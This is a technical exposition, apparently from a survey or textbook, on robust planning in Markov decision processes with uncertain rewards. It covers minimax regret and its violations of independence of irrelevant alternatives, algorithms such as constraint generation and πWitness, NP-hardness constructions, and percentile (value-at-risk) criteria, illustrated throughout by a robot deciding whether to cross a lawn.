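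Expected value and maximin do not behave this way. At odds of nine to one, a robot that maximizes expected value would take the lawn route, which is worth 15 on average, but would still rank the shortcut above the road. A maximin robot would still choose the road.

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives a similar example about a robot that has dropped a delivery of cupcakes. The robot can carry on, go back for new ones, or pay to open the box and check. Checking has the smallest maximum regret, 4,999. If the robot gains a fourth option with twice the gains and losses of carrying on, the maximum regret is 14,999 for checking and 10,000 for carrying on, so the robot carries on instead of checking, even though it never uses the new option.

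This dependence on the menu can lead an agent that replans to abandon its original plan. Suppose the gate to the lawn comes before the fork between the shortcut and the road. A robot that cannot randomise sets out intending to take the shortcut. Once it has passed the gate, only those two routes remain, and if it solves the problem again it will take the road, although it has learned nothing about w. The robot avoids this reversal if it keeps to its original policy, as Meraklı and Küçükyavuz assume it does. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives axioms for a dynamically consistent version of minimax regret, in which later choices agree with the original plan.

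People can also exploit this dependence on the menu. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one in some scenario, a suitable addition to the menu will make it the minimax-regret choice. The addition has to be very good in that scenario and very bad in all the others, like the lawn route. Every other option then has a large regret in that scenario, and the option that was originally best there has the smallest. For example, a firm bidding for a contract could submit a second proposal only to get its first one chosen.

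Minimax regret can give odd results even without manipulation. Britain's National Grid has used it to decide each year which network projects to start. In an example from Anderson and Zachary with three independent projects, X, Y and Z, the planner builds only Y when all three are on the list, but builds both X and Y when Z is left off.

A defender of minimax regret can reply that the lawn route is relevant because it raises the possible loss from being too cautious from 6 points to 26, and an agent that wants to limit its missed opportunities should respond to that. This describes the criterion fairly but doesn't fully answer the objection, because choosing the shortcut over the road still gains 6 points in one case and loses 24 in the other.

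A better reply for MDPs is that the set of alternatives is usually fixed. It contains every policy that the dynamics allow, so an outside party cannot add another. However, the modeller still decides which actions to include, and including an action can change which policy is selected, even if the selected policy never takes that action.

### What the axioms give up and keep

The lawn route example shows that minimax regret violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the principle that adding a new option should not change how two existing ones compare. Critics have known about this since Leonard Savage published the criterion in 1951, and Regan and Boutilier remark that he suggested it without endorsing it. He was harsher later, listing minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices" in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972).

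One consequence is that no fixed score can represent the agent's preferences. Take three policies with these values under three candidate rewards:

| Policy | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If only A and B are available, A's maximum regret is 2 and B's is 3, so the agent picks A. The same calculation leads it to pick B over C and C over A. No single ranking can represent these choices, so *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a regret minimiser by a choice function, which lists what the agent would choose from each menu.

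The axiomatic literature shows what the agent gets in return. It goes back to Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, and Puppe and Schlag restate the 1954 version of his results with small changes. Maximin and minimax regret share a long list of axioms. Within each menu, the agent has a complete and transitive ranking. The labels of the options and of the candidate rewards do not matter, and neither does listing the same candidate twice. An option that is better under every candidate is preferable, small changes in values do not cause jumps, and a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Two further axioms separate the criteria:

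| Change to the problem | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an option | Never changes how the old options compare | Never does so unless the new option is the single best one for some reward |
| Mixing every option with the same gamble | Preserves the ranking if the gamble pays the same under every reward | Always preserves the ranking |

The last row is the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot's trip goes ahead. If it does not, the user gets a lawn-care visit instead, which is worth 100 if w = −3 and nothing if w = 0. The robot's choice of route has no effect on the visit. On average, the shortcut is now worth 5 at w = 0 and 40 at w = −3, while the road is worth 2 and 52, so the maximin choice changes from the road to the shortcut. The minimax-regret choice stays at x = 0.2 because all the regrets are halved.

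*Statistical Decisions under Ambiguity* (Stoye, 2011) identifies independence as the axiom that selects minimax regret over maximin. The reason, from Puppe and Schlag's proof, is that independence lets one mix in a gamble that makes the best value the same under every reward. Regret is then a constant minus the policy's value, and Milnor's argument for maximin completes the proof.

Expected value satisfies both IIA and independence, but it needs a prior. A prior that puts equal probability on every candidate depends on how the candidates are listed, since listing w = −3 twice would double its weight. Anderson and Zachary prove that an agent cannot avoid probabilities if it satisfies IIA and minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of its regrets. Changing a third option can raise the regrets of two others under one reward by the same amount, and IIA requires the ranking of those two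 to stay the same. Only a weighted sum of the regrets guarantees this, and minimising such a sum is the same as maximising expected value. Replacing the maximum with another summary of the regrets therefore won't remove menu dependence unless the agent adopts probabilities.

*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) offers something like a defence of these violations of IIA. It treats them as a sign that the agent perceives ambiguity, meaning that it has no single probability distribution in mind. This defence will not satisfy someone who thinks, as Savage came to, that a rational agent should always have a prior.

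The failures are limited. A new policy can matter only by raising V*, so a policy that is never strictly best for any feasible reward has no effect. The route worth 3 + w in the first version of the example could be added or removed without changing the robot's choice. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this rules out the decoy effect, in which shoppers come to favour a product because a plainly worse version appears beside it. An engineer can therefore also delete dominated policies before solving the problem.

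### The scale of each candidate reward

Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant does not change which policies are best for it. When the reward is known, its scale is therefore a matter of convenience. With several candidates it matters a great deal. If one multiplies all the values under w = −3 by k, the regret of crossing there becomes 24kx, and the robot's choice becomes

x = 6 / (6 + 24k)

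This is 0.2 with k = 1, about 0.02 with k = 10, and about 0.71 with k = 0.1. In each case the user who minds the grass still prefers the road and ranks every gamble between the routes in the same order.

The other criteria have the same problem. At odds of nine to one, the expected-value robot stops taking the shortcut once k exceeds 2.25. Under maximin, making the damage ten times as serious makes the robot less careful. At k = 10, the road is worth 40 under w = −3, so w = 0 becomes the road's worst case and the robot starts crossing the grass with probability 0.15.

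Puppe and Schlag show that regret still involves comparisons between candidate rewards, even though it subtracts values only within a single reward. Their characterisation of minimax regret holds only if the ranges of possible payoffs under the different candidates overlap. If every payoff in one group of candidates is below every payoff in the rest, the same axioms allow an agent to ignore either group completely.

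In the crossing example, the candidates share a unit because the road is worth 4 whatever the user thinks of the grass. Candidates that come from different people, or from separately trained models, may not share a unit. A designer could rescale each one so that the gap between its best and worst routes is 1. The robot would then cross with probability 0.5, because rescaling gives a loss of 6 points from the wrong route the same weight as a loss of 24. That might be a sensible way to share influence between two people, but if the candidates describe one person whose strength of feeling is unknown, it removes the difference in possible losses that the designer was worried about.

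### Randomising against an adversary who does not exist

Randomising in a game stops an opponent from predicting one's move, but the robot has no opponent. The user's feelings about the grass will not change in response to the robot's plans, so it is not obvious what the robot gains by being unpredictable. One time in five, the coin also selects the shortcut, which has a maximum regret of 24, and after seeing that result the robot could still take the road, which has a maximum regret of 6.

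Much of the disagreement is about the order of two operations. The figure of 4.8 comes from averaging over the coin for each w and then taking the worst w. If one instead takes the worst w separately for each result of the coin and then averages, the regret is

6(1 − x) + 24x = 6 + 18x

which is smallest at x = 0. The coin is then useless. But this second calculation lets w depend on how the coin lands, which is exactly what a user with settled preferences rules out. The absence of an adversary therefore supports the calculation that favours randomising. It is a better argument against using the worst case in the first place, and a robot that did have odds would gain nothing from a coin.

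For a fleet making thousands of trips, an average over the coin toss is clearly good enough, because about a fifth of the robots cross and the average loss per trip is close to 4.8 at worst. For a single trip, 4.8 is only an expected loss, and the robot will actually lose either 0 or 6 if the grass is harmless, and either 0 or 24 if it is not. Someone who accepts expected utility for known risks should accept this as well, but someone who has to explain the coin toss to an angry user may not.

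A deterministic policy can sometimes match the maximum regret of a randomised one, because regret depends on a policy only through its occupancy frequencies. Crossing the lawn with probability 0.2 means crossing 2 grass cells on average. If there were a path that cut one corner of the lawn, crossed exactly 2 cells and was worth 5.2 + 2w, the robot could take it every time with the same maximum regret of 4.8. Halpern and Leung point out that some agents find it difficult to randomise, so they do not assume that every mixture is available. If the robot can neither randomise nor cut the corner, it takes the road, with a maximum regret of 6.

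## Computing minimax-regret policies

Comparing two regrets was enough to find the minimax-regret policy in the crossing example, because only two values of w could matter. The same approach works for any finite list of candidate rewards r₁, …, rₖ. The agent first solves k ordinary MDPs to get the optimal values V*(r₁), …, V*(rₖ). These are then constants, and the minimax-regret policy is the solution of one linear program:

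minimise δ over f and δ, subject to V*(rᵢ) − rᵢ·f ≤ δ for i = 1, …, k, and f in F.

For w = 0 and w = −3, the solution is x = 0.2 with δ = 4.8, as before.

A polytope contains infinitely many reward functions, but because regret is convex in r, a policy's maximum regret over the polytope occurs at a corner. The same linear program could therefore be solved using only the corners, but there are usually far too many to list. If each of n rewards has its own interval, the polytope has 2ⁿ corners. An MDP with 10 states and 5 actions has 50 rewards, which gives more than 10¹⁵ corners.

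### Why the problem is hard

Without a list of corners, even evaluating one policy is difficult. Its maximum regret is the largest value of V*(r) − r·f over the polytope. This function is convex, and maximising a convex function is harder than minimising one because it can have many local maxima that are not global. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability 0.1, its regret is 5.4 at w = 0, falls to zero at w = −0.6 and rises to 2.4 at w = −3. A search that starts at w = −1 and always moves uphill stops at w = −3 and returns 2.4, less than half the true maximum.

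Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, prove that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. Independent intervals make the maximin problem easier, but Averbakh and Lebedev (2005), in *On the complexity of minmax regret linear programming*, prove that for linear programs in general, finding a minimax-regret solution is strongly NP-hard even if each objective coefficient has its own independent interval. "Strongly" means that the hardness does not depend on very large numbers in the input.

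Planning in an MDP is a special kind of linear program, so their theorem does not by itself prove hardness for MDPs. But a short construction shows that computing the minimax regret of an MDP remains NP-hard with independent intervals. It starts from the maximum-cut problem, a standard hard problem that involves dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible connect one group to the other.

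Each link has an arbitrary direction. The process starts at a random node, where the agent chooses red or blue. If it chooses red, it has a small fixed probability c of moving to each link that leaves the node. If it chooses blue, it has the same probability of moving to each link that enters the node. With the remaining probability, the process ends. Each link has an unknown reward between −1 and 1, independent of the others, and all other rewards are zero.

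An agent that tosses a fair coin at every node visits each link with the same probability p. A deterministic rival visits a link with probability 2p or 0 if the link joins opposite sides of the cut, and with probability p otherwise. The adversary can set the reward to 1 on links that the rival visits more often than the agent and to −1 on links it visits less often. Ignoring discounting, which only rescales the result, the rival's expected reward then exceeds the agent's by p times the number of links between the two sides. The agent's maximum regret is therefore p times the size of the maximum cut.

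No policy has a smaller maximum regret than the coin toss. Swapping red and blue everywhere in a policy leaves its maximum regret unchanged, and averaging the two versions gives the coin toss. Since maximum regret is convex in f, the coin toss has a maximum regret no larger than the original policy's. An algorithm that computed the minimax regret would therefore also solve the maximum-cut problem. The hard part in this construction is computing the best policy's maximum regret, since the policy itself is easy to guess.

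The construction relies on random transitions. Suppose instead that transitions are deterministic, there is no discounting, and a robot can use each stretch of road at most once. The adversary sets a stretch's reward to its upper bound u if a deterministic rival uses it and to its lower bound l otherwise. If the agent uses the stretch with probability f, the rival gains u(1 − f) + lf by including it. This amount does not depend on the rest of the rival's route, so finding the strongest rival is ordinary route planning. By duality, the problem becomes a single linear program.

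### Why planning backwards fails

The usual way to solve a large MDP is dynamic programming, which finds the best action at the last stage and then works backwards. Robust versions of dynamic programming for the maximin criterion choose the worst parameters separately at each stage. Regan and Boutilier argue that choosing them separately does not suit minimax regret because it gives the adversary too much power.

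Adding the worst-case losses at each stage can overstate a policy's maximum regret. Suppose an agent can take a known reward of 0.5 or continue to a fork with options A and B, each of which pays an unknown amount between 0 and 1. Its policy is to continue and take A. The maximum regret is 1, which occurs if A pays 0 and B pays 1. A stage-by-stage calculation also finds a loss of 1 at the fork, but it adds a loss of 0.5 at the first stage, where the worst case is that both options pay 0. The total of 1.5 is impossible because no policy can earn more than 1. It is too high because the calculation uses a payoff of 0 for B in the first-stage loss and a payoff of 1 for B in the loss at the fork.

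Independence does not fix the problem, because the rewards of A and B are already independent here. Independence is enough for maximin because a policy's value depends only on the rewards it can collect. Regret also depends on V*, and so on the rewards of options the policy does not take. Those rewards must stay the same throughout the calculation.

### Constraint generation

Regan and Boutilier keep the reward consistent by treating the whole problem as one optimisation and adding its constraints as they are needed. The method keeps a short list of candidate rewards and alternates between two steps:

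1. The master problem is the linear program for a finite list, applied to the current list. Its solution is a policy f and a value δ. Since the list leaves out most of the feasible rewards, δ is a lower bound on the minimax regret.
2. The subproblem finds the feasible reward that gives f its largest regret. This maximum regret is an upper bound on the minimax regret. If it equals δ, then f is optimal and the method stops. Otherwise the new reward joins the list.

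In the crossing example, suppose the list starts with w = 0. The master problem gives the shortcut with δ = 0. The subproblem gives a regret of 24 at w = −3, so the method adds that reward to the list. The master problem then gives x = 0.2 with δ = 4.8. The subproblem also gives 4.8, so the method stops.

The master problem is about as easy as an ordinary MDP, so nearly all the computation goes into the subproblem. There both the reward r and the rival's policy g are unknown, and their product r·g would make the program quadratic and nonconvex. Regan and Boutilier avoid the product by representing the rival through its value function. In its essentials, their mixed-integer program is to maximise

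Σₛ p₀(s)V(s) − r·f

subject to

- Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)
- V(s) ≤ Q(s,a) + M(1 − I(s,a))
- Σₐ I(s,a) = 1, with each I(s,a) equal to 0 or 1
- Cr ≤ d

I(s,a) is 1 if the rival takes action a in state s. M is large enough that the second constraint has no effect on the other actions. For the chosen action, the constraint limits V(s) to Q(s,a), and the maximisation raises it to that limit, so V is the value of the rival's policy. A small M makes the program easier to solve. Regan and Boutilier calculate M from two ordinary planning problems, one with every reward at its highest possible value and the other with every reward at its lowest.

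The exact method uses one binary variable for each state-action pair and is practical only for small MDPs. On random MDPs with ten states and five actions, the gap between the upper and lower bounds shrank quickly in the early rounds. A user who can accept a small error can therefore stop early and still know the size of the remaining gap.

A faster approximation drops the requirement that I(s,a) be 0 or 1. Fractional values can add part of M to V, so the resulting value is too high. The corresponding reward is still feasible, however, and solving an ordinary MDP for it gives the policy's actual regret under that reward. In Regan and Boutilier's tests on random MDPs, the average error in minimax regret was well under 10% and did not grow with the number of states. In a computing example with 90 states and 10 actions, each minimax-regret calculation took less than 3 seconds.

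The relaxed subproblem can miss the worst reward. Convergence is then no longer guaranteed, and the reported regret may be too low, so a designer who wants a worst-case guarantee cannot rely on that value. The designer can check the final policy by solving the exact subproblem once at the end.

Regan and Boutilier also considered alternating between finding the best rival for a fixed reward and finding the best reward for a fixed rival. Each step is a linear program, but the procedure can stop at a local maximum that is not the global one. If the robot crosses with probability 0.1 and the search starts at w = −1, the best rival takes the road, and the best reward for that rival is w = −3. The road is still the best rival there, so the search ends with a regret of 2.4, although the maximum is 5.4.

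### Using the nondominated policies

The maximum regret of f is always attained against a nondominated policy, so an agent that has a list g₁, …, gₘ of all the nondominated policies can replace the mixed-integer subproblem with m small linear programs. Program i finds the reward r that maximises r·gᵢ − r·f, and the largest of the m maximum values is the maximum regret of f.

The list also makes it possible to write the whole problem as one linear program. The duality step that worked for maximin replaces each inner maximisation with a certificate zᵢ:

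minimise δ over f, δ and z₁, …, zₘ, subject to δ ≥ d·zᵢ, Cᵀzᵢ = gᵢ − f and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and f in F.

Xu and Mannor proposed a version that represents f as a mixture of nondominated policies. Regan and Boutilier found that this version took more than 100 seconds on small random MDPs with over 1,000 nondominated policies, and that the version above was only slightly faster. Constraint generation with the small linear programs worked best, taking about a tenth as long as the mixed-integer method.

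These comparisons leave out the time needed to find the nondominated policies. Regan and Boutilier find them with πWitness, an algorithm adapted from the Witness algorithm for partially observable MDPs. It looks for small changes to known policies that would improve them under some feasible reward. For a policy f, a state s and an action a, let f^(s:a) be the policy that starts with action a if the initial state is s and otherwise follows f. If the process can start in any state and f is not optimal for a reward r, at least one of these changes improves f under r. So if the current list Γ′ is incomplete, some such change to a policy in Γ′ beats every policy in Γ′ for some feasible reward.

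The algorithm starts with the optimal policy for any feasible reward. For each policy on the list and each pair (s,a), it solves the linear program

maximise δ over r and δ, subject to δ ≤ r·f^(s:a) − r·f′ for every f′ in Γ′, and Cr ≤ d.

If δ is positive, the reward r is a witness that a policy is missing from the list. The algorithm finds the optimal policy for r, adds it and searches again. When no change to any policy gives a witness, the list is complete. In the crossing example, starting from w = 0 puts the shortcut on the list. Switching to the road at the fork beats it by −6 − 10w, which is largest at w = −3, so the road joins the list. No further change gives a witness, so the search ends.

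The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and the number of nondominated policies. Minimax regret is therefore easy for any class of MDPs in which that number grows only polynomially. The number depends much more on how many unknowns the reward has than on the size of the MDP. With a reward that depends on two attributes of the state, Regan and Boutilier found an average of 3.5 nondominated policies for 4 states and 11 for 64 states. Then they fixed the number of states at 64 and varied the dimension of the reward:

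| Reward dimension | Average number of nondominated policies | Average πWitness runtime |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of nondominated policies also varied a lot between MDPs. At dimension 8, the standard deviation was 5,514, almost as large as the average. These results are a reason to build rewards from a few features, such as the single grass weight w. If every state-action pair has its own unknown reward, even an MDP with a handful of states can have more than 1,000 nondominated policies.

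### Working with part of the list

An agent may not need every nondominated policy. Let Γ̃ be a partial list of these policies, and let ε be the largest gap, over all feasible r, between V*(r) and the value of the best policy in Γ̃. If the adversary can choose only policies in Γ̃, the maximum regret of any policy is underestimated by at most ε. Regan and Boutilier show that the calculated minimax regret is therefore at most ε too low, and that the resulting policy's maximum regret is within 2ε of the best possible.

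If the agent can still choose any policy in F, the second bound tightens to ε. Let f̃ be the policy selected using the partial list. Its apparent maximum regret is no higher than the true minimax regret, because the restricted adversary is weaker. Its actual maximum regret is at most ε above the apparent one, and so at most ε above the minimax regret.

πWitness can build a good partial list by first examining changes to the policies that most increased the achievable value when added. In tests with 256 states and a six-dimensional reward, the relative error in minimax regret fell below 2% after 500 policies. Finding those policies took just under two hours on average, but computing minimax regret with them took less than 0.4 seconds. An agent that has to recalculate its policy many times as it learns about one user can find the policies in advance.

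Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, found a faster way to build the list. Each linear program in πWitness compares a candidate with every policy found so far, so the programs grow with the list. Oh and Kim instead use the fact that a policy is optimal for r exactly when no single change of action improves it. This condition is a set of linear inequalities in r, so the rewards for which a policy is optimal form a polytope, and these polytopes together cover the feasible set. In the crossing example, the shortcut is optimal from −0.6 to 0 and the road from −3 to −0.6.

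Oh and Kim's algorithm starts in one region and checks each face for a feasible reward on the other side. It solves the MDP for that reward, adds the optimal policy if it is new, and later explores the new region in the same way. Each region has at most one face per state-action pair, and the work per region does not depend on how many regions have already been found, so the total time is linear in the number of nondominated policies. In their experiments the algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than πWitness, but it still has to visit every region, and there may be as many regions as deterministic policies.

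They also tested an approximate version that follows random straight lines through the feasible set and collects the policies whose regions the lines cross. On MDPs with 64 states and a four-dimensional reward, which had 10,697 nondominated policies on average, it brought the error in minimax regret below 5% in 26 seconds with 730 policies. The partial version of πWitness took 243 seconds but needed only 72 policies. Each later regret calculation is faster with a shorter list of policies, so πWitness can be the better choice despite its slower search.

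Neither method gives the value of ε for its partial list, so the user does not know how far to trust the result. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, solve this problem with an algorithm that divides the feasible set into regions, according to which policy on the partial list is best, and checks only their corners. Within a region, the value of the best listed policy is linear in r and V* is convex, so the shortfall is convex and is largest at a corner. The algorithm solves the MDP at each corner, adds the optimal policy for the corner with the largest shortfall to the list, and updates the regions. At every step, the largest shortfall is exactly ε for the current list.

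With only the shortcut on the list, the single region is [−3, 0], and the shortfall is 0 at w = 0 and 24 at w = −3. Adding the road splits the interval at w = −0.6, where the shortfall is zero, so the list is complete. On random MDPs with 128 states, ε fell below 1% of its initial value with 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% with 2,000. The algorithm was faster than πWitness on small problems, but its advantage narrowed as the reward dimension increased.

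The list can also change as the agent learns more. When a user's answer shrinks the feasible set, some previously nondominated policies are no longer optimal for any remaining reward. The agent can replace them with policies that matter in the smaller set. Regan and Boutilier tested this on a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The reward had 12 unknown weights, and they kept less than 5% of the nondominated policies so that minimax regret could be recalculated within a second. With a fixed list, the upper bound on regret stalled at about 18% of its initial level after roughly 40 questions. When the system updated the list during the ten-second wait for each answer, the bound reached zero after about 60 questions.

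### Sampling and uncertain transitions

A simpler way to handle a large feasible set is to sample rewards from it and solve the linear program for the sample. The result is exact for the sampled rewards, but the true minimax regret can be much higher. If the robot samples only w = −0.5 and w = −1, a policy that crosses with probability x has regret 1 − x for the first reward and 4x for the second. The linear program gives x = 0.2, which happens to be the right policy, but its optimal value is 0.8, while the true minimax regret is 4.8. A sample used for worst-case planning has to cover the extremes of the feasible set, rather than only being representative, which is enough for estimating averages.

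Sampling is more important when the transitions are uncertain too. *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) uses samples that each specify a complete MDP, with both rewards and transitions, so a sample can preserve any dependence between the parameters. The simple linear program no longer works, because the same policy has different occupancy frequencies under each transition model. Requiring them all to come from one policy means multiplying unknown action probabilities by unknown visit counts. If the policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current state, a mixed-integer program can find the best one exactly, but it scales badly.

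Ahmed and colleagues therefore also propose an approximation called cumulative expected myopic regret. It adds up, over the states that the policy visits, the gap in immediate reward between the chosen action and the best available one. This is easy to compute recursively but can be misleading. Suppose an agent can either accept a reward of −1 now to receive 10 at the next step, or do nothing and receive 0 at both steps. Accepting the initial loss has a myopic regret of 1 and a true regret of 0, while doing nothing has a myopic regret of 0 and a true regret of 9.

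Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, replace the myopic difference with one that takes later rewards into account. Their model has costs and a goal state, but in the notation used here the loss from taking action a in state s is

gap(s,a) = V*(s) − [r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′)]

where V*(s) is the optimal value when starting from s. The regret of a policy π from state s is then

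reg(s) = Σₐ π(s,a) [gap(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) reg(s′)]

This regret Bellman equation is exact for a single known MDP. Each step adds back the optimal value that the previous step subtracted, so only the optimal value at the start and the rewards the policy collects remain.

Rigter and colleagues let an adversary choose a sampled MDP after every action and solve the resulting game backwards. They claim that this gives the exact minimax regret if the parameters of each state-action pair vary independently. The example with options A and B contradicts that claim. Its rewards are independent, but the calculation gives a regret of 1.5 for a policy whose maximum regret is 1, because the adversary can change the optimal values between steps. A corrigendum they attached to the paper in 2023 describes an error in the original.

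The method still gives a valid upper bound on a policy's regret, since an adversary who can switch between models is at least as strong as one who must choose a single model. Rigter and colleagues tighten the bound by making the adversary keep the same model for n steps at a time. The agent then plans n steps ahead at each state by solving a mixed-integer program. Doubling n never worsens the best bound if the agent may use everything it has observed within each block of steps. But the size of each program grows exponentially with n, and the time needed to solve it can grow exponentially with its size.

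Their experiments all used dependent parameters, so the results did not rely on the claim of exactness. One domain was a treatment problem with 20 levels of health, seven days and three treatments, where each of 15 sampled MDPs represented a different way patients might respond. Rigter and colleagues divided each policy's maximum regret by that of the worst method on the same problem, so lower scores are better. Over 250 random problems, their method with deterministic plans scored 0.60 on average for n = 1 and 0.50 for n = 3, while the average computing time rose from 5 to 78 seconds. Myopic regret scored about 0.9 regardless of plan length. The exact mixed-integer program for deterministic policies did well in the other two domains but could not solve these treatment problems within the 600-second limit.

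## Percentile guarantees and chance constraints

A minimax-regret policy has to limit its loss under every feasible reward, however unlikely. An agent with a reward posterior can instead accept a small probability of failure and ask for the best guarantee in the remaining cases. If ε is the acceptable probability of failure, the percentile criterion is to

maximise y over f and y, subject to P(r·f ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε and f in F.

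The condition on the probability is a chance constraint, which requires an inequality to hold with at least a stated probability. The largest y that satisfies it for a given policy is the policy's value at risk, or its guarantee at confidence 1 − ε. Setting ε = 0 gives the worst case and ε = 0.5 gives the median. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, describe ε = 0.05 as a typical choice. They also note that y is useful as a forecast, because if it is too low, people can collect more data or try another approach before deploying the policy.

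Uncertainty in the estimates can matter even when data are plentiful. *Decision Making and Reinforcement under Learning Parameter Uncertainty* (Mannor, 2007) describes a clothing retailer with 1.7 million customers that had to decide when to mail catalogues. Across 250 subsamples of 657,000 observations each, the estimated average value per customer had a standard deviation of $2.

In the crossing example, the shortcut is worth 10 with probability 0.9, so at 90% confidence the shortcut guarantees 10 and the robot takes it. At 95% confidence the guarantee must also cover w = −3, so the robot takes the road, as it does under maximin.

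A 90% guarantee doesn't depend on how bad the other 10% of cases are. If the harsh penalty were w = −3,000, the shortcut would be worth −29,990 in that case and the robot would still take it. CVaR avoids this problem by averaging over the bad cases, and it is easier to optimise. The percentile criterion also has an abrupt cut-off. If the probability of w = −3 were 0.101 instead of 0.1, the shortcut's 90% guarantee would drop from 10 to −20, and few designers know their posterior that precisely.

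One advantage of ignoring sizes is that the percentile criterion ranks policies the same way even if the user's utility is an unknown increasing function u of the policy's value, because a policy that guarantees a value of y also guarantees a utility of u(y). The user only has to specify an acceptable chance of failure, whereas maximizing expected utility would require knowing how strongly the user dislikes very low totals.

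### Checking a policy is easy but finding the best one is hard

To evaluate a fixed policy, the agent draws reward functions from the posterior, computes r·f for each, and sorts the results. About 18,400 samples are enough to estimate the probability that r·f reaches a given y to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, however many states the MDP has.

The error in y itself also depends on how many values lie close to the percentile. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula in which the required number of samples grows with the inverse square of the probability density there. The crossing example is an extreme case, because the shortcut's value is never between −20 and 10. In roughly half of all large samples, w = −3 would appear more than 10% of the time, which would put the shortcut's 90% guarantee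 at −20.

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report Delage and Mannor's result that optimising the guarantee is NP-hard for general reward distributions. Mannor notes that this is true even when the transitions are known.

The difficulty shows up in a short construction based on the vertex-cover problem, which is to decide whether some k nodes of a network touch every link. The process starts at a random link, the agent picks one of the link's two end nodes, and the process ends. There are n equally likely reward functions, one for each node. The function for node v gives −1 for picking v and 0 for every other choice.

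A policy's value under that reward function is 0 if it never picks v and negative otherwise. To guarantee a value of 0 with probability 1 − k/n, the policy can pick at most k distinct nodes. Since it has to pick one end of every link, those nodes touch every link, so finding the policy solves the vertex-cover problem. Randomising doesn't help, because picking v with any positive probability makes the value negative under v's reward function. The hard part is deciding which reward functions to give up, since the remaining problem is a maximin linear program.

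The same criterion can be easier to optimize when the randomness comes from single runs. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, split that problem into two levels. The inner level finds the policy with the lowest probability of earning less than a target λ, and the outer level adjusts λ. With a finite horizon, the inner problem is an MDP whose enlarged state can record how much the agent has earned so far. An agent that never observes its reward can't track this total. Fixing the target doesn't make the agent's problem easy either, since the vertex-cover construction already fixes the target at 0.

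### The Gaussian case

One important exception is a Gaussian posterior. Suppose the reward vector is normally distributed with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Then r·f is also normal, with mean μ·f and variance fᵀΣf, so

P(r·f ≥ y) = Φ( (μ·f − y) / √(fᵀΣf) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability is at least 1 − ε exactly when

μ·f − z√(fᵀΣf) ≥ y, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε).

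The multiplier z is 1.28 at 90% confidence, 1.64 at 95% and 2.33 at 99%. The best policy maximises the left-hand side over F. The square root is the length of the vector Σ^½f, so it is convex in f. If ε is at most 0.5, z is not negative and the left-hand side is concave. The problem is then a second-order cone program, a generalisation of a linear program that can be solved efficiently. If ε is above 0.5, z is negative, so the agent gains from uncertainty and the left-hand side is convex. Maximising a convex function is much harder.

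Mannor points out that this problem differs from ordinary planning only in its penalty term. When the rewards are independent with equal variance σ², the penalty is zσ‖f‖, the same penalty that Gadot and colleagues derived for a worst case over a ball of radius zσ. Mannor also explains that a Gaussian posterior is reasonable when each reward has a normal prior and the observation noise is normal, because the posterior is then normal as well.

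Delage and Mannor's test problem was a machine with 50 stages of wear that costs almost nothing to run at first. Most repairs cost about 130 with a variance of 1, but one cost at the worn-out end has a mean of 100 and a variance of 800. In a single choice between the two, the high-variance cost is lower on average, but its upper limit at 99% confidence is about 166, compared with 132 for the ordinary repair. The ordinary repair is better at any confidence level above about 86%.

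A Gaussian approximation can be badly wrong when the posterior is not normal. The two-point posterior over w has mean −0.3 and standard deviation 0.9, so the shortcut's value has mean 7 and standard deviation 9. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation gives the shortcut these guarantees:

| Confidence | Two-point posterior | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 4.7 |
| 90% | 10 | −4.5 |
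| 95% | −20 | −7.8 |

The Gaussian is too pessimistic at 90% confidence and too optimistic at 95%. Under the Gaussian, the robot takes the road at any confidence above about 63%. It also implies a 37% chance that w is positive, which would mean that the user likes tyre tracks.

### Letting the solver choose which samples to give up

For other posteriors, the agent can work with samples r₁, …, rₙ that have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz formulate the percentile problem as a mixed-integer program with one binary variable per sample. If the transitions are known, it is to maximise y over f in F, y and b₁, …, bₙ, subject to

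- rᵢ·f ≥ y − M(1 − bᵢ) for every i
- Σᵢ pᵢbᵢ ≥ 1 − ε
- each bᵢ equal to 0 or 1

If bᵢ = 1, the policy has to reach y under rᵢ. If bᵢ = 0, the constant M is large enough to switch that constraint off. The second line requires the samples with bᵢ = 0 to have a total probability of at most ε.

To fix some of the binary variables in advance, Meraklı and Küçükyavuz compute the highest and lowest values any policy could have under each sample, which takes two ordinary planning problems per sample. The percentile of the highest values is an upper bound on y, and that of the lowest values is a lower bound. If even the best policy for a sample has a value below the lower bound, the solver must drop that sample's constraint. If every policy's value under a sample exceeds the upper bound, the constraint always holds. In the crossing example at 90% confidence, these bounds place y between 4 and 10.

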